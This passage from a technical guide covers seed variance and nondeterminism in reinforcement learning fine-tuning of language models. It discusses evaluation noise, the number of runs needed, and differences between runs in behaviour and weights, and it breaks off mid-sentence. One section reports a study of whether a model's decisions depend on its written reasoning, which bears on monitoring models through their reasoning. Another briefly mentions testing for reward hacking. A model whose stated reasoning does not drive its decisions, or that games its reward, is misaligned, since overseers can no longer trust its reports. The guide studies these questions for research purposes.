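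**Asynchronous rollouts.** Many developers save time by having some GPUs generate rollouts while others update the policy. If the trainer takes rollouts as they arrive, a short delay on one machine can move a rollout into a later batch, or mean that an older version of the policy produced it. The seed does not control this timing. The practical effect may be small. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026), three seeds had nearly indistinguishable reward and validation curves in stable runs, though the experiment did not isolate the effect of arrival order.

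Tiny rounding differences can change a reinforcement learning run because each step samples so many tokens. To sample a token, the program draws a random number and picks the token whose share of the probability range contains it. With the same random number, a rounding difference changes the choice only if the number falls almost exactly on a boundary between two tokens. Suppose this happens once in a million tokens. A step with 512 rollouts of 4,000 tokens each samples about two million tokens, so about two rollouts would switch to a different token in the first step. The rest of those rollouts and their rewards may then differ, and the next update will change the weights differently.

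Real runs can diverge within a few steps. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that the losses of two post-training runs with the same seed, base model and sharding settings agreed for two steps and differed from the third step on. But different weights or losses don't necessarily mean different behaviour, because two models can differ in every weight and still give nearly the same answers.

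### What exact repeatability costs

In Thinking Machines Lab's own test, the standard software generated 1,000 short responses in 26 seconds, while the batch-invariant version took 42 seconds, about 62% longer. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, later cut the slowdown to about 34%. With another project, slime, they extended the method to fully reproducible reinforcement learning.

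The slowdown from making answers repeatable depends heavily on the workload. *LLM-42* (2026) found that when one of 11 requests in a batch needed a repeatable answer, throughput for the whole batch fell by 56%. Xin and colleagues found that the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, a similar program, took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard modes. Some of the largest slowdowns occurred on servers whose queue of requests kept growing, which wouldn't happen in a training run that waits for each batch to finish.

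Their own system, Detent, keeps the fast kernels and fixes only the few values that let the batch affect the choice of kernel. In tests on three models with up to 70 billion weights, all 512 rollouts per model replayed bit for bit when the researchers changed the other requests in the batch. Time per token over a whole reinforcement learning step rose by up to 18%. The guarantee holds only while the model, hardware set-up and settings stay the same. An exact repeat of a whole training run also requires deterministic weight updates and the same rollouts in the same batches.

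Changing the number of GPUs can also alter the order of addition. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) introduced kernels that add in the same tree-shaped order however many GPUs share the work. The kernels also make the sampling and training programs compute identical token probabilities, which helps because a mismatch can destabilise training. *DeepSeek-V4* describes deterministic, batch-invariant kernels for every stage from pretraining to deployment and calls their overhead minimal. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) mentions a simpler remedy, LayerCast, which stores weights in 16 bits but does every calculation in 32. The higher precision reduces rounding differences but does not eliminate them.

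Making runs deterministic helps developers find the causes of differences between them, because once numerical noise is gone, any difference must come from something the developer changed. Five bit-identical runs count as only one observation, however, so they cannot be used to measure variation.

An easier approach is to run a few same-seed repeats on ordinary software and compare their spread with that of runs with new seeds. If the two spreads are similar, numerical noise alone can produce about as much variation as changing the seed, and fixing the seed gives little control. *WinDOM* reports no same-seed repeat of its training, so readers cannot tell how much of its 0.9-point range comes from the seed and how much from numerical noise.

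### A checklist for repeated runs

The developer should first choose the level of repetition that the claim requires. Showing that one checkpoint trains reliably requires runs from that checkpoint with new seeds. Showing that the whole recipe trains reliably also requires runs from new supervised checkpoints.

Fix these for all runs at that level:

- The starting checkpoint, with a file hash to confirm that it is identical, unless the repeat includes the stage that produces it.
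- The reward program, or the weights of the reward model if the repeat doesn't retrain it.
- The length of training and the rule for choosing the final checkpoint. *WinDOM* saved ten checkpoints per GRPO run and reported the one with the best average on outside benchmarks. Choosing the best checkpoint separately for each run can hide part of the variation.
- The type and number of GPUs, the software versions and the batch settings.

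Vary these:

- The choice of prompts, their order and the sampling of rollouts, each with its own seed if the budget allows.
- The supervised checkpoint, for a claim about the whole recipe, with at least two reinforcement learning seeds from each.
- Nothing at all in at least two runs, to measure numerical noise.

Record these:

- Every seed and what it controls, including seeds that a library sets by default.
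- Whether the program used deterministic kernels for both sampling and weight updates.
- Interruptions, and whether the program restored its random generators afterwards.
- In asynchronous training, which version of the policy produced each rollout and which update used it.
- Loss and reward at every step, which help locate where two runs first separate.
- Every run started, including crashed and abandoned ones, because leaving them out can make the recipe look more reliable than it is.

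## Measuring the spread in test scores and choosing the number of runs

Suppose two runs of the same recipe score 50% and 52% on a mathematics test. Chance in training may have made one model better. But scores also rise and fall from one checkpoint to the next, so the gap may depend on when each run stopped. A model that samples its answers also gets a slightly different score each time, so the gap may come from the evaluation. If these sources of noise are independent, their variances add up:

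variance of a reported score = variance between training runs + variance between checkpoints + variance of one evaluation pass / K

K is the number of evaluation passes, or times the model answers every question. Raising K shrinks only the last term, but extra passes usually take far less compute than extra training runs, so it makes sense to raise K first.

Averaging several checkpoints reduces checkpoint noise. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026), a study of models trained on programming problems, averaged the last four checkpoints of each run for one comparison. Picking the best checkpoint instead inflates the score. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best score will be 1.5 points too high on average. This does little harm if checkpoints are chosen the same way for every run. But comparing the best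 of ten checkpoints for a new method with the final checkpoint for an old one would show an average gain of 1.5 points even if the methods were equally good.

### How evaluation noise swallowed reported gains

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran 20 evaluations of each of nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion weights, changing only the seed for sampling answers. Two of the three tests were small mathematics competitions, AIME'24 with 30 questions and AMC'23 with 40. One extra correct answer on AIME'24 raises the score by 3.3 points.

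The paper reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between passes, but 15 is too high for a standard deviation. If answers are sampled independently, the standard deviation for a pass over 30 questions is at most 9.1 points, and it is that high only when the model has an even chance of answering every question correctly. The 15-point figure more likely describes the gap between the best and worst passes. The paper's main results are easier to use. They come from ten passes per model on the small competitions and three on the larger tests. Most of the standard deviations there are between 3 and 7 points on AIME'24 and below 2 on MATH500, which has 500 questions.

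Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-evaluated published models under the same set-up. The table shows means and standard deviations over ten passes for some of these models. Each began as R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's reasoning, and then went through reinforcement learning.

| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B (starting model) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
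| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but the re-evaluation found no statistically significant improvement. The paper also counts STILL-3 as showing no significant improvement, although its result is closer. Its 6-point gain on AIME'24 is 2.6 standard errors, which would be significant at the 5% level if it were the only comparison. But the paper compares nine such models with the same starting model, and STILL-3 gained only 1.7 points on AIME'25. DeepScaleR gained about 8 points on both tests, and the paper treats its improvement as real.

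Reinforcement learning still produced some gains many times larger than the noise. Three recipes that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had not been trained on R1's reasoning, raised its MATH500 score from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4%.

Hardware can also affect scores. When Hochlehnert and colleagues evaluated the same model on five computer clusters, its AIME'24 score varied by up to 8 points. Some of that variation is probably sampling noise, because averages of ten passes would typically span about 4 points across five clusters even if the hardware made no difference.

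The paper recommends at least ten passes on small tests. For R1-Distill-1.5B, ten passes reduce the standard error on AIME'24 from 4.8 to 1.5 points, and the difference between two such models has a standard error of 2.1 points. Ten passes are therefore enough to detect most 8-point gains but not most 2-point gains. The paper trained no models and evaluated only one finished model per recipe. DeepScaleR's result is good evidence that this particular model improved, but another run of the same recipe might have gained less.

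The choice of score also affects the noise. Cao, Wen and Chen (2026), in *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, sampled 256 answers to each of 90 AIME problems. For pass@1, the chance that a single answer is correct, averaging over all 23,040 answers gives a standard error below 0.35 points. For pass@256, the chance of at least one correct answer in 256, each problem gives only one result, solved or unsolved. If 20 of the 90 problems each had an even chance of being solved, pass@256 would have a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Sampling more answers from one model also doesn't show how a model trained with another seed would have scored, and the paper's main comparison used only one training seed, 42.

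Rankings can also depend on the number of attempts allowed per problem. On AIME'24, DeepScaleR beat its starting model by 9.0 points at pass@1 but by only 0.2 at pass@10. II-Thought beat its starting model by 2.5 points at pass@1 but trailed it by 3.6 at pass@10. A developer who makes claims about both scores therefore needs to measure the spread between runs for each.

### What repeated training runs have shown

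The table below covers experiments that repeated the reinforcement learning stage from the same starting model. Spreads are in percentage points. The standard deviations for *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) are calculated from the scores of its individual runs. VC-PPO is a version of PPO that trains its value network, which estimates expected reward, before reinforcement learning begins.

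| Experiment | Model | Test | Runs | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues, GRPO | Qwen3-8B-Base | Average of six mathematics tests | 3 | Scores 50.2, 50.2, 49.5; standard deviation 0.4 |
| Shan and colleagues, VC-PPO | Qwen3-8B-Base | Average of six mathematics tests | 3 | Scores 50.4, 51.2, 50.9; standard deviation 0.4 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 32 billion weights | Programming problems | 3 per reward | Standard deviation at most 0.5 |
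| Zheng and colleagues | 7 billion weights | Programming problems | 3 per reward | Standard deviation about 0.7 to 1.0 |
| Fu and colleagues | 7 billion weights | Judging whether it can answer a question | 3 | Scores 69.2, 67.7, 67.2; standard deviation 1.0 |
| *WinDOM* | Small models | Locating items on a screen | 3 | Range 0.9 on the main test, 0.4 and 0.6 on two others |

The spreads are small next to the differences between the agents that Henderson and colleagues trained from scratch. But models with similar total scores can differ more in how they fail. Zheng and colleagues trained some models with a reward that checked programs only on small inputs, and others with a reward that used all the tests. On hard problems, programs from the 32-billion-weight models trained on all the tests gave wrong answers or crashed in 49.0% of cases, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points between runs.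 The standard deviation of overall accuracy on the benchmark was only 0.2 points.

Variation may be larger for agents that carry out long tasks on a computer. In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on eight sources of tasks, one source per run. The average score on three tests ranged from 14.1% to 21.7%, a spread of 7.6 points. They compare this spread with a run-to-run variation of 2.0 points and conclude that the choice of source matters.

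That conclusion is safe for the best source, which scored 4.3 points above the next, but weaker for the other seven, which spanned only 3.3 points. The gap between the best and worst scores grows with the number of runs, even if nothing else changes. If the 2.0 points were the gap between the best and worst of three repeats, for example, seven repeats of a single source would span about 3.2 points on average. Evaluation noise also adds to the spread. Raoof and colleagues ran each test three times, and the standard errors they give for the best source imply an error of about 0.9 points in its average score.

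### Why published spreads differ tenfold

R1-Distill-1.5B's scores on AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 4.8 points, while the average scores of the three GRPO runs by Shan and colleagues had a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Most of this twelvefold difference could come from how the researchers measured the scores.

Shan and colleagues averaged 16 answers per problem, which divides the standard deviation from evaluation noise by four and would reduce it from 4.8 points to 1.2. Their three GRPO models scored 26.5%, 24.2% and 24.6% on AIME'24, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, so the models differed on this test about as much as repeated evaluations of a single model would.

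Averaging over six tests reduces the noise further, because a lucky score on one test often offsets an unlucky score on another. R1-Distill-1.5B has similar scores to these models on five of the six tests. If these models are equally noisy, evaluation alone would give their average scores a standard deviation of about 0.34 points. The observed standard deviation is 0.40, so training would account for little of the spread.

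However, the runs do seem to differ on one test, Minerva Math, where they scored 42.1%, 44.2% and 42.6%. The standard deviation is 1.1 points, about four times what would be expected from evaluation noise. This difference isn't visible in the average over six tests.

Some papers give a standard deviation, and others give the range between the best and worst runs. For normally distributed scores, the range averages 1.7 standard deviations with three runs and 3.1 with ten. Ranges therefore need to be converted before they are compared with standard deviations. Dividing a range by the average for its number of runs gives an estimate of the standard deviation.

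Zheng and colleagues found that the spread in test scores was about twice as large for a model with seven billion weights as for one with 32 billion. They suggest that smaller models are more sensitive to the seed. Their data fit this, but they compared only two models, which also had different supervised training.

A standard deviation estimated from three runs is very uncertain. For normally distributed scores, the 95% confidence interval runs from about half the estimate to six times the estimate. The GRPO estimate of 0.40 points is therefore compatible with a true value between 0.2 and 2.5 points, and two experiments with the same true spread could easily produce very different estimates. Ten runs would narrow the interval to between 0.7 and 1.8 times the estimate. Pooling runs from several recipes also narrows it, if the recipes have similar spreads. Combining the GRPO and VC-PPO runs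 gives a standard deviation of 0.41 points, with an interval from about 0.25 to 1.2 points.

### How many runs a claim needs

Researchers call each group of runs in a comparison an arm. Suppose each arm has n runs whose scores have a standard deviation of σ. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To be significant at the 5% level, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors. To reach that level in 80% of experiments, which is known as 80% power, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger still, or 2.80 in total. Solving for n gives

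runs per arm ≈ 15.7 × (standard deviation / difference)²

| Standard deviation between runs | To show a 1-point gain | To show a 2-point gain | To show a 5-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 point | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 points | 63 | 16 | 3 |
| 5 points | 392 | 98 | 16 |

Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs. The smallest entries are too low, because the formula applies when the standard deviation is known. If the developer has to estimate it from the same runs, four runs per arm give about 65% power instead of 80%, and reaching 80% takes five or six. With only one run per arm, the developer can't estimate the standard deviation.

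Single runs are also easy to misread. If the standard deviation is 1 point, two runs of the same recipe will differ by at least 1 point 48% of the time. A paper that compares one baseline run with one run of a new method could therefore report a gain of at least 1 point about one time in four, even if the method has no effect.

The last row of the table describes a developer who evaluates each run with one pass over a test like AIME'24. Evaluating each run 16 times would reduce the evaluation noise from 5 points to 1.25, and about six runs per arm would then be enough to show a 2-point gain. This takes about as many evaluation passes as 98 runs with one pass each, but only a sixteenth of the training. If training added a standard deviation of 1 point, the developer would need about ten runs per arm, and no amount of extra evaluation would reduce the number of runs below four per arm.

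The same formula gives the number of evaluation passes needed to compare two finished models. If AIME'24 scores have a standard deviation of 4.8 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 90 passes per model, well above the minimum of ten that Hochlehnert and colleagues set.

Even a small number of training runs can take a lot of compute. Zheng and colleagues used 256 GPUs for about 44 hours for each run of their 32-billion-weight model without tools. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, showing a 1-point gain would take eight such runs, or about 90,000 GPU-hours. Three runs per arm are plenty for their main claim, because the effect was large. Programs from models rewarded only on small inputs ran out of time or memory on 17.3% of hard problems (standard deviation 1.3 points), compared with 8.7% (standard deviation 0.9 points) for models trained on all the tests.

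The evidence for GenAC, the new method of Shan and colleagues, is less clear. GenAC replaces the value network with a language model that reasons in words before estimating the expected reward. Its only run scored 51.9%, 1.9 points above the GRPO average and 1.05 above the VC-PPO average. Shan and colleagues call it clearly distinguished from both. Assuming that GenAC runs vary as much as the others, a t-test with the pooled standard deviation gives p ≈ 0.02 against GRPO and p ≈ 0.09 against VC-PPO. The advantage over GRPO is fairly convincing, but the advantage over VC-PPO could be luck. Two more GenAC runs would have helped more than further repeats of the baselines, because the single run contributes three-quarters of the variance in each comparison.

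### Runs that never reach the results

These calculations assume that the published runs are a fair sample of the runs the developer started. Leaving out runs that crashed, collapsed or looked unpromising makes a recipe seem better and more consistent than it is. Suppose a recipe's successful runs average 50% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, but one run in four collapses and scores 20%. The average over all runs is then 42.5%, and the standard deviation is about 13 points.

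The formula above is of little use for such a recipe, because the recipe's scores form two separate clusters. Reporting how often runs fail, along with the average and spread of those that succeed, is more informative. If a new method fails more often than the baseline, comparing only the successful runs favors the new method.

A developer who reports everything can still miss the problem. With a failure rate of one in four, three runs will all succeed 42% of the time. When every run in an experiment succeeds, the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible depends on the number of runs:

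| Runs, all successful | Highest failure rate compatible with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 59 | 5% |

Three runs with nearly identical scores are good evidence that a large gain is real, but only weak evidence that the next run will succeed.

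## Measuring differences in behaviour that test scores miss

Two runs can earn the same score by solving different problems. Suppose run 1 alone is right on 10% of a test's questions and run 2 alone is right on another 10%. Their scores are equal, but only one of them is right on 20% of the questions. In general, if run 1 alone is right on a share a of the questions and run 2 alone on a share b, their scores differ by a − b, while the runs differ on a share a + b of the questions. Two runs can also solve the same problems in different ways. For example, one may write much longer answers, which accuracy doesn't measure.

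### Equal accuracy, different answers

Years before GRPO existed, researchers noticed that test scores could miss differences between supervised fine-tuning runs. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on the same task in separate runs. The runs scored similarly on the standard test set but differently on unfamiliar sentences.

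Runs can also give different answers on the standard test itself. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. For every pair of runs, they measured agreement, the share of questions that both runs answered the same way. The table shows three tasks with two possible answers each. Its last column gives the agreement expected if two runs with that accuracy made their mistakes independently.

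| Task | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between runs | Agreement | Agreement if mistakes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | 85.1% | 0.24 points | 94.8% | 74.6% |
| QNLI: does this sentence answer the question? | 94.5% | 0.16 points | 96.8% | 89.7% |
| QQP: do these two questions mean the same? | 92.0% | 0.07 points | 96.0% | 85.3% |

The runs shared many of their mistakes, but far from all. On BoolQ, two runs typically gave different answers to 5.2% of the questions. Because the answers are yes or no, one run was right whenever the two disagreed. Each run was the correct one in about half of these cases, or about 2.6% of all questions, so the disagreements almost cancelled out in the accuracy scores.

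Both experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show how often this happens after reinforcement learning. Classifiers like these also usually start with a new, randomly initialised output layer, whereas reinforcement learning runs from a shared checkpoint normally don't.

Agreement is harder to measure for a model that samples its answers, because such a model disagrees with itself. If a policy answers a question correctly 80% of the time, two of its attempts will be both right or both wrong only 68% of the time. Two identical policies would also agree only 68% of the time. A fair comparison therefore samples each run several times per question and sets the agreement between runs against the agreement within each run. If the runs answer a question correctly with probabilities p₁ and p₂, then

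average agreement within runs − agreement between runs = (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose two runs have probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 of answering a question correctly. Two independent answers from the same run are both right or both wrong 82% of the time for the first run and 50% for the second, or 66% on average. For one answer from each run, the figure is 50%. The gap of 16 points is the square of the difference between the two probabilities, 0.4². Averaged over a whole test, the gap is zero only if both runs have the same chance of success on every question.

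### Response length

In *QLPO*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a variant of GRPO that produces shorter answers. To check its stability, they trained two models with three seeds each, using both ordinary GRPO and their variant, and scored the final checkpoints on five tests. The table covers the ordinary GRPO runs. Its starting values are the starting models' average scores on the same five tests.

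| Model and measure | Before training | After GRPO (mean) | Standard deviation between runs | Size of change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, accuracy | 65.4% | 68.7% | 0.5 points | 6.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, answer length | 7,952 tokens | 9,256 tokens | 1,076 tokens | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy | 37.3% | 43.0% | 0.7 points | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, answer length | 2,466 tokens | 2,095 tokens | 245 tokens | 1.5 |

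Training raised accuracy by many times the spread between runs, but its average effect on answer length was only slightly larger than the spread. On these estimates, training the larger model lengthens its answers on average, but about one run in nine would shorten them, so a developer who trained once could get the direction of the effect wrong. Sampling noise in the evaluation probably explains little of the spread in length, because each length is an average over five tests with at least three answers per question.

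Length may have varied more than accuracy because the reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct, so it did not directly favour long or short answers. The recipe included a KL penalty, but its coefficient was only 0.01.

Claims about length can therefore require more runs than claims about accuracy. By the formula used for test scores, showing a 10% change in the larger model's answer length would take about 21 runs per arm, while showing a 1-point change in its accuracy would take about four. Chen and colleagues report that answers were slightly longer when GRPO used 16 rollouts per prompt instead of eight, but for Qwen2.5-3B the difference was 220 tokens, less than one standard deviation between runs. Their main claim is better supported, since their own method cut that model's average length from 2,095 tokens to 1,071.

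### How much a decision depends on the stated reasoning

Runs can also differ in how they reach their decisions, which matters to anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO to follow a group conversation and decide whether to speak. The model wrote out its reasoning before each decision.

To test whether the reasoning mattered, the model had to decide again under two conditions. In one, its reasoning was cut off halfway. In the other, the reasoning was replaced with neutral filler text of the same length. If the content of the reasoning influences the decision, keeping half of it should change fewer decisions than replacing it with filler. Before reinforcement learning, cutting the reasoning in half changed 27.7% of decisions and filler changed 40.3%. The difference of 12.6 percentage points, reported as 0.126, is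 called the dependence gap.

Mendi and Bent then ran GRPO with two rewards and three seeds for each.

| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 |
| Correct decisions, with a bonus if the decision depends on the reasoning | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 |

With the plain reward, the gap changed sign between runs. In the second run, half of the model's own reasoning altered more decisions than meaningless filler did. All three gaps were statistically significant across the test conversations (p ≤ 0.02), but the significance tests did not account for variation between runs. Three researchers who each trained one model with this recipe could therefore have published conflicting conclusions, all with significant results.

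It is unclear whether the bonus worked. The average gap was 0.084 with it and 0.029 without it, but the difference of 0.056 has a standard error of about 0.054, so it could easily be luck. Mendi and Bent likewise conclude that variation between runs exceeded the difference between the rewards, and recommend treating the training run as the unit of comparison.

Without a reported test score for each seed, this experiment can't show that runs with equal scores behaved differently. The training recipe may also have been unusually sensitive to chance. In about 15 of every 16 groups, all the rollouts received the same reward, so the policy could learn only from the few remaining groups.

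### Traits that stay fixed across seeds

Some traits seem to come out the same in every run. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek. They repeated one recipe with three seeds, which set the order of the data and the starting values of the added LoRA weights. These runs were supervised, although the project later used reinforcement learning.

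All three models reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning was 132 to 152 words long. But their accuracy was 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, and 10%, 41% and 3% of their answers, respectively, lacked the final line the prompt asked for. A single average also didn't show where the errors came from. In one case, changing the seed cut the share of true statements that a model labelled as true from 84.7% to 17.3%, because it answered "unknown" instead.

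Kirouane and Petrocheilos conclude that language and length are stable across seeds, while accuracy varies too much to be usable. The GRPO result was nearly the opposite, with stable accuracy and unstable length. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because length in the Greek runs varied about as much as accuracy, with standard deviations of 7% and 6% of the mean. Length seems stable because training reduced it so much, from about 1,010 words in the original model to about 144, whereas accuracy changed by less than one standard deviation. Kirouane and Petrocheilos acknowledge that the language measure was at its maximum in every run, so it could hardly vary.

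A trait that is stable under one training recipe may vary under another. The spread between runs is more useful when compared with the change that training produces.

Reinforcement learning might also remove some differences that remain after supervised training. In one of the project's released models, it reduced the share of answers that missed the requested format from 24% to 2.5%. If it had the same effect on every supervised checkpoint, runs that started with very different rates of format failure would end with much closer rates.

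### Which weights two runs change

Two runs can also be compared by their weights, which doesn't require choosing any prompts. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after training. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, depending on the model, with 86.0% unchanged in DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Supervised fine-tuning left only about 6% to 15% unchanged.

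They also trained two models from the same Tulu 3 checkpoint with different seeds. Each run changed 36.7% of the weights. Of the weights changed by one run, 60.5% were also changed by the other, compared with the 36.7% expected if each run had changed weights at random. Both runs changed the same 22% or so of the model's weights, and each changed another 14.5% that the other did not.

This experiment appears to have used DPO, which Mukherjee and colleagues count as a form of reinforcement learning. Two GRPO runs may overlap less, because each trains on its own rollouts.

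The number of weights that count as unchanged depends heavily on how change is measured. Many models store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which has finer steps for small numbers than for large ones. A weight near 0.02 can move only in steps of about 0.0001, so a much smaller change leaves the stored value the same. Near 0.0005, the steps are about 0.000004. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, so a weight near 0.0005 could move two steps and still count as unchanged.

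Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a tolerance that scales with the size of the weight and counted 53.8% of DeepScaleR's weights as unchanged from its starting model. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, applied the fixed tolerance to DeepScaleR and got 77.4%.

Mukherjee and colleagues argue that most weights receive no updates at all, but Zhu and colleagues argue that many weights receive updates too small for bfloat16 to store. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate to make the updates larger, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They still find a pattern in where the larger changes occur, and attribute it to the structure of the pretrained network. The pattern's overlap disappeared when they rotated the network's weights in a way that left its outputs the same.

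To measure this pattern, they compared five models trained from R1-Distill-1.5B. For one block of the network, they divided the number of weights that both models in a pair had changed by the number that at least one had changed. This overlap was between 55% and 60%, depending on the type of weight, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. By the same measure, the overlap between Mukherjee and colleagues' two runs with different seeds was about 43%, compared with 22% expected by chance.

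The five models' developers used different data and algorithms, and some trained for mathematics while others trained for code. Training for different skills can thus change many of the same weights, so overlap in which weights changed is weak evidence that two runs produce models that behave alike.

Overlap also ignores the direction of each change. Suppose one run raises two weights by 1, while another raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1. Both runs change the same weights, but their updates are at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0. Wu and colleagues found cosine similarities near 0 in almost every layer for two pairs of models that had started from the same weights. The models in each pair also came from different recipes, so updates from two seeds of one recipe might be more closely aligned.

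Two runs can behave alike even if the cosine similarity between their weight updates is low. Each update combines changes that training consistently produces with random changes from that run's rollouts. If the random part is nine times as large as the shared part in squared length, the cosine similarity is only 0.1, even if the shared part produces all the improvement in behaviour.

Models with nearly identical weights can still get different scores. Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model with an on-policy method called PRIME, then repeated the training while allowing changes only to the weights that had changed the first time. The two models matched on 90.5% of their weights. They scored 69.8% and 72.2% on MATH500, and the gap was wider on the hardest problems, at 40.3% and 45.5%. Evaluation noise may account for some of this gap. Mukherjee and colleagues add that all the weights match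 at a looser tolerance of 0.0001, but that is informative only if training moved many weights by more than that.

### What averaging two policies can show

A developer can check whether two runs made compatible changes by averaging the two models weight by weight and testing the resulting network. If it performs about as well as either fine-tuned model, the changes don't interfere much, and researchers often describe the models as lying in the same basin, a connected region of weights that all work well. Networks trained from different random starts usually stop working when averaged this way.

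Two models can behave differently even when their average performs well. Suppose a toy policy has a separate logit for each of three responses, where A and B are correct and C is wrong. One run ends with logits of 10, 0 and 0 and almost always answers A. Another ends with 0, 10 and 0 and almost always answers B. Their average has logits of 5, 5 and 0, so it chooses A and B equally often and C only 0.3% of the time. The average is nearly always correct, although the two runs almost never give the same response.

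Wu and colleagues merged two seven-billion-parameter models trained with RLVR and tested the result on school mathematics problems. Every standard merging method they tried produced a model less accurate than the average of the two originals. The same methods improved accuracy when used to merge two supervised models. Wu and colleagues suggest that random exploration leads separate reinforcement learning runs to different "shortcuts" through the space of possible weights, so the weight changes don't work when combined.

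The experiment doesn't isolate randomness as the cause. The two RLVR models came from different recipes, so their changes might have clashed even without any randomness in training. The supervised models also started with low accuracy, so they had more room to improve. Merging models trained with the same recipe but different seeds would test the explanation more directly.

The merged model may also perform badly because averaging weakens each update. When two updates are at right angles, the average keeps only half of each run's change, which may not be enough. A developer can check this by moving one trained model halfway back to its starting weights. If that model performs as badly as the merged one, weakened updates could explain the failure without any conflict between the runs.

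### A procedure for comparing runs

The developer needs two reference points for every measurement below. Repeating the evaluation on a single model shows how much difference sampling alone produces, and evaluating the starting model shows how far training moved the trait. Choosing the traits and prompts in advance also helps, because someone who tests 20 traits at the 5% level will find one apparent difference on average even if the runs are identical.

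1. **Compare the output distributions.** Sample responses from run 1, calculate the log-probability that each run gives them, and average the difference. This estimates the KL divergence between the runs and requires no answer key. The calculation should then start from run 2's responses as well, because the two directions can give different results. Two runs that have moved from a 50/50 split to 90/10 and 10/90 are equally far from the start, but their KL divergence from each other is 1.76. Harmless differences in wording can inflate this measure, and rare behaviours hardly affect it. A response that one run gives once in 10,000 attempts and the other once in 100 million adds only about 0.0009.

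2. **Measure agreement on each prompt.** Sample several answers per prompt from each run and subtract the agreement between runs from the average agreement within runs. This finds cases where gains and losses cancel in the total score. It misses differences in how the runs reach their answers, and if it counts only right and wrong, it also misses cases where they make different mistakes.

3. **Measure traits that the reward ignores.** Useful ones include answer length, format failures, the language of the reasoning and how much decisions depend on it. Each needs its own estimate of the spread between runs. A difference in length can produce apparent differences in other traits. Kirouane and Petrocheilos tried to measure repetitive reasoning, for example, and found that every measure they tried mainly tracked length. This step can only find differences in traits that the developer thought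 to measure.

4. **Test unfamiliar prompts.** A KL penalty determines the best policy only on the training prompts, so this is where theory gives least reason to expect agreement. The set should include tasks unlike those in training, instructions that conflict, and situations where reward hacking would pay. However large the set, two runs that agree on all of it may still differ on a kind of prompt it leaves out.

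5. **Compare the weights.** Report the share of weights that both runs changed alongside the share expected by chance, the rule for counting a weight as changed, and the cosine similarity of the updates. If the runs seem compatible, test their average too. These measurements can help explain a difference in behaviour that the other steps have found, but they can't rule one out, because a small change to the weights can alter an answer and a large one can leave every answer the same.

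## Testing how far the pretrained model fixes the result

Repeated runs start from the same base model, which may determine most of what they can learn. If reinforcement learning only makes some of the base model's existing responses more common, an effect called sharpening, then all runs are limited to the same set of responses and can differ only in how often they produce each one. If training also creates abilities the base model lacked, two runs could acquire different ones. Researchers disagree about which happens. Much of the evidence comes from giving a trained model and its base model many attempts at the same problems.

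### The pass@k test

Pass@k is the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A base model that succeeds in 1% of attempts therefore has a pass@256 of about 92%. If training raises its success rate to 50%, pass@1 rises by 49 points, but pass@256 rises only from 92% to nearly 100%. Training made the model much more likely to give an answer it could already find, although the gain in pass@1 alone could suggest a new ability.

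Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers sample n answers, count the number c that are correct, and calculate

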